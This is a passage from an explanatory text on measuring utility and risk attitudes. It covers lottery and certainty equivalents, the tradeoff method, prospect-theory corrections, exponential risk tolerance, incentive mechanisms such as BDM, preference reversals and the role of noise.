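In *Lottery Equivalents* (1986), McCord and de Neufville tried to avoid the certainty effect by replacing the sure amount with a second lottery. To measure the utility of $500, an analyst can ask what chance p of $1,000 is as good as a 50% chance of $500, where both lotteries otherwise pay nothing. Under expected utility, 0.5 × u($500) = p, so the utility of $500 is 2p. The analyst doesn't use any answer in a later question, so errors do not spread as they do in chaining.

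The repair does not remove the probability weights, however. The man with straight-line utility would match the 50% chance of $500 with a chance of about 13%, because he overweights small probabilities. The analyst would then record a utility of 0.26 for $500, when the correct figure is 0.5. An ordinary probability question would have given 0.65, so for him the repair produces a larger error in the opposite direction.

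The tradeoff method of Wakker and Deneffe removes the weights altogether. Suppose a coin toss pays $1,200 on heads and nothing on tails. The analyst offers another toss that pays only $1,000 on heads and asks what it would have to pay on tails to be just as good. Call the answer x₁. The analyst then puts x₁ in place of nothing in the first toss and asks again, which gives x₂. If heads has weight w, the two answers mean that

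(1 − w)(u(x₁) − u($0)) = w(u($1,200) − u($1,000))

(1 − w)(u(x₂) − u(x₁)) = w(u($1,200) − u($1,000))

The right-hand sides are the same, so u(x₂) − u(x₁) = u(x₁) − u($0), whatever w is. Each further answer adds another equal step in utility. The man in the example says $145, then $290, then $436. Without weighting he would have gone up by $200 each time, but the steps are equal in both cases, so the analyst correctly finds a straight line. The weight cancels only if it stays the same from question to question, so heads must always be the better result.

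The tradeoff method doesn't need known probabilities, and in one experiment Wakker and Deneffe used investments whose returns depended on an election, without giving any. In the other, people chose between operations that would leave them with different numbers of years to live. After the tradeoff questions, the researchers asked certainty equivalent and probability equivalent questions about the same range of outcomes. If expected utility were right, the three probability equivalents should have averaged 25%, 50% and 75%. They averaged 54%, 70% and 88% for life-years, and 36%, 56% and 79% for money. The certainty equivalents were much closer to the tradeoff answers. They showed significantly more risk aversion than the tradeoff answers for life-years, but did not differ significantly for money.

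This supports the view that probability questions exaggerate caution, although everyone answered the tradeoff questions first and there is no independent measure of a person's true utility. The tradeoff method is also more demanding, because people have to compare two lotteries at a time, usually answer more questions, and build each answer on the one before. In the life-years experiment, nine of the 54 participants broke basic rules, left questions blank or could not answer. Another four gave answers that rose so quickly that no lifespan was long enough for the last question.

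More recently, *Equal Tails* (2015) proposed keeping the familiar questions but giving both options the same best and worst outcomes. For the coin toss, one way to do this is to replace the sure amount S with a lottery that gives a 50% chance of S, a 25% chance of $1,000 and a 25% chance of nothing. By the independence axiom, this should not change the S that matches the toss. The man with straight-line utility, who valued the toss at $421 in the ordinary question, now names $468, closer to the correct $500. In the paper's experiment, the modified certainty and lottery equivalents gave results consistent with the tradeoff method. However, the modified question is more complicated, because a lottery with three outcomes replaces a simple sum of money.

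An analyst can also leave the questions alone and correct the answers. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility*, propose formulas that allow for both weighting and loss aversion. For a probability question, they assume that the sure amount is the reference point. If its utility is u, on a scale from 0 to 1, winning is a gain of 1 − u and losing is a loss of u. The person is indifferent when the weighted gain equals the weighted loss multiplied by the loss-aversion factor λ, so

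u = w⁺(p) / (w⁺(p) + λ·w⁻(1 − p))

where w⁺ and w⁻ are the weights for gains and losses. For a certainty question, the reference point can be the worst outcome, so that nothing counts as a loss and u = w⁺(p).

Suppose the woman who values the coin toss at $400 also says that a sure $400 is as good as a 70% chance of $1,000. Under expected utility, her first answer implies a utility of 0.5 for $400 and her second implies 0.7. With Tversky and Kahneman's median figures (γ of 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses, and λ of 2.25), both answers give a utility of 0.42. In the 2001 experiment, the corrections removed the discrepancies between the two kinds of answer.

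The 1992 figures worked less well in a larger test. Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues (2005), in *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk*, asked 65 economics students in Murcia about two states of ill health, using five methods in sessions at least a week apart. They made ten comparisons between methods for each health state and length of life. Six to nine of the ten showed significant differences before any correction, and four to seven still did after correction with the 1992 figures. Using figures fitted to the students' own answers reduced the number to between one and four, but an analyst would have to ask many extra questions to get those figures. The main problem was that the students seemed to overweight small probabilities less than the standard formula assumes.

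The formulas also depend on a guess about the reference point. In a certainty question, Sprenger takes the reference point to be the lottery, while the correction above uses the worst outcome. If someone values the coin toss at $500, Sprenger's account gives them straight-line utility, so the utility of $500 is 0.5, but the correction gives 0.42.

Most analysts have kept using the expected utility formula because they did not know how large a correction to make, but leaving it uncorrected also has consequences. In the published version of the Murcia study, Bleichrodt et al. (2007) cite research in which the utility of a single health state ranged from 0.48 to 0.80 depending on the procedure, a difference that could easily change the recommended treatment.

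The alternative is to ask clients to reconsider inconsistent answers, as in Keeney and Raiffa's routine. Wakker and Deneffe prefer this when the purpose is to advise a client, and they cite evidence that clients accept the process more readily when analysts tell them about inconsistencies and encourage them to revise. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker later recommended the formulas for cases where such a conversation is not possible. Reconsideration may change little, as Tversky found, but a formula uses an average person's weights, which the client may not share. That matters less in a survey, where the aim is often to find an average, than in advice to one person, who can be asked to reconsider.

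## Measuring attitudes to risk

Economists usually use the risk premium to measure how cautious someone is without drawing their whole utility curve. Farquhar classifies people by their risk premiums for coin tosses that pay the same amount above or below some average. Someone is risk-averse if the premium is positive for every such toss, risk-neutral if it is always zero and risk-seeking if it is always negative. Many people fit none of these classes because they are cautious about some lotteries and bold about others.

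An analyst can narrow the choice of utility curve by checking how the risk premium changes as the person gets richer. A man with square-root utility values a coin toss between $0 and $1,000 at $250, which is $250 less than its expected value, so his premium is $250. If the analyst adds $1,000 to both prizes, he values the toss at about $1,457 and his premium falls to $43. If the analyst doubles the original prizes, his premium doubles to $500. Only power and logarithmic curves make the premium grow in proportion to the prizes. Only straight lines and exponential curves leave it unchanged when the analyst adds the same sum to both prizes.

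The family of utility functions an analyst fits can determine how people are classified. Musser, Wetzstein and colleagues found in *Classification of Risk Preferences with Elicited Utility Data* that fitting different families to the same sample's answers reversed how they classified people. Some answers also fit badly whatever the analyst does. Farquhar mentions people who seem too cautious when the two prizes are close together and much less cautious when they are far apart.

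### Exponential utility and risk tolerance

The exponential curve is convenient because one number describes it. For a risk-averse person it is u(x) = 1 − e^(−x/R), where R is a sum of money called the risk tolerance. The larger R is, the closer the curve is to a straight line. To find the certainty equivalent (CE) of a lottery, we set its utility equal to the lottery's expected utility, writing E[ ] for the expected value:

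1 − e^(−CE/R) = 1 − E[e^(−x/R)]

CE = −R·ln(E[e^(−x/R)])

If R is $1,000, then for the coin toss e^(−x/R) is 0.368 when the person wins $1,000 and 1 when they win nothing, which averages 0.684. The logarithm of 0.684 is −0.38, so the toss is worth about $380 and the premium is about $120. The woman who said $400 would have a risk tolerance of roughly $1,200. Adding $1,000 to both prizes multiplies each e^(−x/R) by the same factor, so the certainty equivalent rises by exactly $1,000, to about $1,380.

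The formula gives implausible values when the stakes are large compared with R. With R still at $1,000, a coin toss for $10,000 is worth $693, and raising the prize by any amount would add no more than a few cents. An R that suits one decision may therefore be useless for one with larger stakes.

Analysts can estimate R by asking for the largest sum the client would accept in a bet with an even chance of winning that sum or losing half of it. They take the answer as R. This works because, when the sum equals R, 0.5 × e^(−1) + 0.5 × e^(0.5) is 1.008, close to the 1 that a bet exactly as good as no bet would give. Such a bet is slightly worse than no bet, and with R at $1,000 its certainty equivalent is about minus $8. The client is indifferent when the sum is 0.96R, so this estimate understates R by about 4%.

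Loss aversion can cause a much larger error than that, because the question mixes a gain with a loss. Someone with linear utility who gives losses twice the weight of gains would be indifferent to the bet at every size, so the question would have no single answer.

### Oil operators and executives

Some of the first utility curves from business came from oil drillers. Charles Jackson Grayson Jr. studied the drilling decisions of independent operators for a Harvard doctorate in 1958, and the American Oil & Gas Historical Society notes that the work became a monograph in 1960. Oil & Gas Journal's *Software Uses Risk Attitude in Prospect Appraisal* credits him as the first to recommend utility theory for exploration ventures, where the average payoff does not reflect how much capital a firm could lose.

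In *Two-Piece von Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Functions*, Fishburn and Kochenberger (1978) split 30 curves at a target, as described earlier. Ten of the curves were Grayson's, and 13 were curves that Ralph Swalm drew for business executives. Ten of Swalm's 13 were risk-seeking for losses and risk-averse for gains. Only one of the eight of Grayson's oil curves that could be classified on both sides of the target had that shape. The two groups may have differed less than it appears from these counts, because Swalm asked for certainty equivalents and Grayson asked for probabilities.

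Across the 30 curves, utility was typically almost five times as steep below the target as above it. The target was usually zero, but for four of the ten oil operators it was a loss. A single exponential curve would miss this change in slope at the target, which is the most striking feature of the answers.

Swalm also found that lower-level managers were usually more cautious than senior ones. Their utility curves seemed to reflect the sums they were used to handling as individuals more than their company's finances, and they readily admitted to putting their careers first. A company that adopts a manager's certainty equivalents may therefore be basing its decisions on the manager's personal concerns. *Risk taking over gains and losses* (1989) asked oil executives for the lowest price their firm should accept for its share of a hypothetical exploration venture. When the venture could only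 lose money, they were more often risk-seeking than risk-averse.

Such measurements have doubtful predictive value. In *Risky Curves*, Friedman and Sunder (2011) describe Hans Binswanger's experiment with more than 100 farmers in India, who each picked one of eight even-chance bets. The safest paid 50 points either way and the riskiest paid 0 or 200. The farmers grew more cautious as the stakes rose, but their measured attitudes did not predict whether they adopted the new farming techniques of the "green revolution". This result alone is weak evidence, because a farmer's decision to buy fertiliser depends on much besides his attitude to risk. But Friedman and Sunder's review of 60 years of such research found few successes, and they concluded that nobody had found a utility curve useful for predicting choices in new situations.

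### Paying people to name an honest price

A subject who names a price in a hypothetical question loses nothing by being careless. BDM, the mechanism described earlier for probabilities, can attach real money to a price as well:

1. The experimenter gives the woman the coin toss and asks for the lowest price at which she would sell it.
2. A computer draws an offer at random between $0 and $1,000.
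3. If the offer is at least as high as her price, she sells the toss and receives the offer.
4. If the offer is lower, she keeps the toss and plays it.

If the toss is worth $400 to her, she does best to name a price of $400, for the same reason that an honest reserve price was best in the auction described earlier.

That reasoning assumes she judges each possible offer separately. Karni and Safra (1987), in *Preference Reversal and the Observability of Preferences by Experimental Methods*, proved that the mechanism reveals certainty equivalents for all lotteries only if people follow expected utility. By naming a price, she in effect chooses one large lottery that combines the random offer with the toss. The independence axiom lets her ignore the rest of that lottery when she considers any one offer. Without the axiom, she may prefer the combined lottery she gets by naming a price other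 than her certainty equivalent.

The error can be large. Suppose the man with straight-line utility and Tversky and Kahneman's probability weights does treat the package as one lottery. He values the coin toss at $421, but his best price is about $409. He values a 10% chance of $1,000 at $186, but his best price is only about $32, because asking for more would raise his chance of ending up with nothing.

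People may not combine the two stages this way. In *The Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism and generalized utility theories*, Keller, Segal and Wang (1993) tested Karni and Safra's account against one in which people fail to reduce a two-stage lottery to a single-stage one. The second account fitted their data better.

Price lists, like those in Sprenger's experiment, replace the named price with a series of choices between a lottery and a sure amount. A person's certainty equivalent lies between the sure amounts in the two rows where their choice changes. In the well-known version by Charles Holt and Susan Laury, both options are lotteries. Friedman and Sunder give an example in which the safer lottery pays $2 or $1.60 and the riskier one pays $4 or $0.10. In both lotteries, the chance of the larger prize is 10% in the first row and rises by 10 percentage points a row. Someone who cares only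 about the average payout switches to the riskier lottery in the fifth row, and a risk-averse person switches later.

Experimenters usually pay for one row drawn at random, so a list can have the same problem as BDM if people see it as one large lottery.

The answer also depends on whether the question is worded as a purchase, a sale or a choice between gifts. In the earlier example of a person with square-root utility and $1,000 in the bank, the selling price was higher than the buying price. A choice between gifts would give the same answer as a sale, because it leads to the same final wealth. All three amounts are equal at every level of wealth if utility is linear or exponential. With exponential utility and a risk tolerance of $1,000, they would all be $380.

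In practice, sellers and buyers may also be reluctant to change what they have. Farquhar points out that this reluctance cannot affect a choice between gifts in the same way, because what the person has will change whichever gift they take.

### When prices and choices disagree

A 90% chance of $400 and a 30% chance of $1,200 both pay $360 on average. Someone might choose the first over the second but price the first at $340 and the second at $380. If these prices were true certainty equivalents, the person should have chosen the second.

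*Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971) reports three experiments in which subjects chose between pairs of bets and later priced each bet separately. Subjects who had chosen the safer bet often put a higher price on the riskier one. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggested that people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downwards, but not far enough. A choice between two bets has no such natural starting point.

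If this is right, stating a probability instead of a price should reduce the problem. *Response mode and stochastic choice together explain preference reversals* (2015) compared the two and found fewer reversals with probability equivalents. A model of random variation in choice could explain the remaining reversals.

In a 2010 study by the economists William Harbaugh, Kate Krause and Lise Vesterlund, subjects were risk-seeking for unlikely gains and likely losses, and risk-averse for likely gains and unlikely losses, when they named prices for gambles. Prospect theory predicts this pattern. But when the subjects chose between each gamble and its expected value, their decisions looked no different from random choice.

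Preference reversals mostly go one way, so mistakes alone might seem unable to explain them. *Is Preference Reversal Just Stochastic Variation?* notes that people choose the riskier bet but put a higher price on the safer one much less often than they do the opposite. Many psychologists concluded that people have no stable preferences to measure and instead construct them to suit each question. Some economists thought that prices, choices or both were biased measures of preferences.

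### What noise can explain

O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, show that both conclusions may be premature, because noise can make choices and valuations disagree even when preferences are stable. Suppose the coin toss is worth $400 to the woman, but her answers include random error, with a standard deviation of $100 when she chooses and $50 when she names a value. She should prefer the toss to $350, but she will choose the $350 about 31% of the time. She will value the toss below $350 only about 16% of the time. She therefore looks more cautious when she chooses, although her preference is the same.

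When the sure amount is $450, the pattern reverses. She chooses it 69% of the time but states a certainty equivalent below it 84% of the time, so she seems more willing to take risks when choosing than when stating a value. The two percentages agree only at $400, where both are 50%. An experimenter who expects them to agree therefore assumes either that choices and valuations are equally noisy or that the sure amount matches the average person's certainty equivalent.

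O'Donoghue and colleagues proposed a looser test. If errors and preferences are symmetric and independent of each other, the two percentages may differ but should fall on the same side of 50%. They applied it to 323 earlier experiments, most of them on preference reversals, and to 424 newer ones in which the same people made choices and gave valuations.

| Result | 323 earlier experiments | 424 newer experiments |
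|---|---|---|
| More people preferred the safer option in choices than in valuations | 72% | 80% |
| The difference was significant on the traditional one-sided test | 56% | 56% |
| The percentages fell on opposite sides of 50% | 45% | 23% |
| They did so by a statistically significant margin | 20% | 12% |

On the looser test, 80 to 90% of the experiments are consistent with stable preferences. Noise may also explain why choices so often looked more cautious. In the newer data, about 70% of the observations came from choices where the amount on offer was below the average valuation, and noisier choices would look more cautious in those cases, as in the $350 example.

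However, the looser test is easy to pass. The newer experiments form 84 groups, each combining one valuation question with choices at several amounts. This let O'Donoghue and colleagues make two estimates of the average preference in each group, one from choices and one from valuations, assuming that preferences and errors follow bell curves. The two averages differed significantly in 77% of the groups by one estimation method and 82% by another.

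Choices implied more risk aversion than valuations did in about half of the groups, and less in the other half. The type of question mattered more. Choices tended to look more cautious when people compared a sure amount with a two-outcome lottery, as in the coin toss, while valuations tended to look more cautious for three-outcome lotteries. Comparisons between two-outcome lotteries showed no consistent difference.

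This stronger test could also fail because its assumptions are wrong, and the valuations were not symmetric. But the old claim that choosing makes people more cautious than pricing no longer looks like a general rule. O'Donoghue and colleagues advise experimenters to collect both kinds of answer from the same people. If preferences are stable, valuations measure them more precisely, since choices were about twice as variable.

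### Paired valuations and sets of curves

Newer studies led by Christina McGranaghan used valuations to test expected utility itself. Suppose someone prefers $400 for sure to a 50% chance of $1,000. Under expected utility, cutting both chances to a fifth shouldn't change the preference, so they should prefer a 20% chance of $400 to a 10% chance of $1,000. Many people instead switch to the larger prize, which is called the common ratio effect. Random errors can produce the same pattern, because the reduced lotteries are closer in value and errors change more of the choices between them. In 2024 McGranaghan and her colleagues therefore asked people, for each pair, what amount would make the two options equally attractive. Under expected utility, the two amounts should match. The researchers found no systematic common ratio effect.

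Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) reply in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* that noise can bias average valuations too. For example, the man with square-root utility values the coin toss at $250. If he misjudges its utility of 0.5 by 0.06, in either direction with equal chance, he says $194 or $314, which averages $254. When the chances are a fifth as large, the same error in the lottery's utility becomes an error of 0.3 in the utility of the prize. He then says $40 or $640, which averages $340. The two averages differ by $86, even though he follows expected utility apart from the errors.

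Echenique and Tserenjigmid prefer to test whether the majority choice changes between the two pairs. By that test, 41% of 143 earlier experiments show the common ratio effect and 7% show its reverse. In McGranaghan's own data, the effect and its reverse each appear in 10% of cases. The result depends heavily on which prizes and probabilities the experimenter picks, so neither side has settled how common the effect is.

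Noise also makes it hard to tell a curved utility function from distorted probabilities. *Theory as Data Compression* (Cueva, 2026) simulated people who followed expected utility and gave noisy certainty equivalents for 50 lotteries. Two standard statistical criteria selected expected utility only 48% of the time. Otherwise they selected a rival theory with linear utility and weighted probabilities, which was flexible enough to fit the noise. A criterion that penalised this flexibility selected expected utility 99% of the time.

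An analyst can also work with a set of possible curves instead of choosing one. In *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall*, Zhang, Delage and Xu (2026) keep every combination of utility and weighting functions that fits the answers so far, and choose each new question to shrink that set. To decide how much capital to hold against a financial loss, they take the highest figure that any remaining combination implies. This extends the bounding technique described earlier from a single certainty equivalent to whole curves. The result is cautious, and a few answers may leave a wide range. They have tested the method only on simulated answers from a known set of preferences. With real clients, a single careless answer could rule out the correct curve unless the analyst allows for error.
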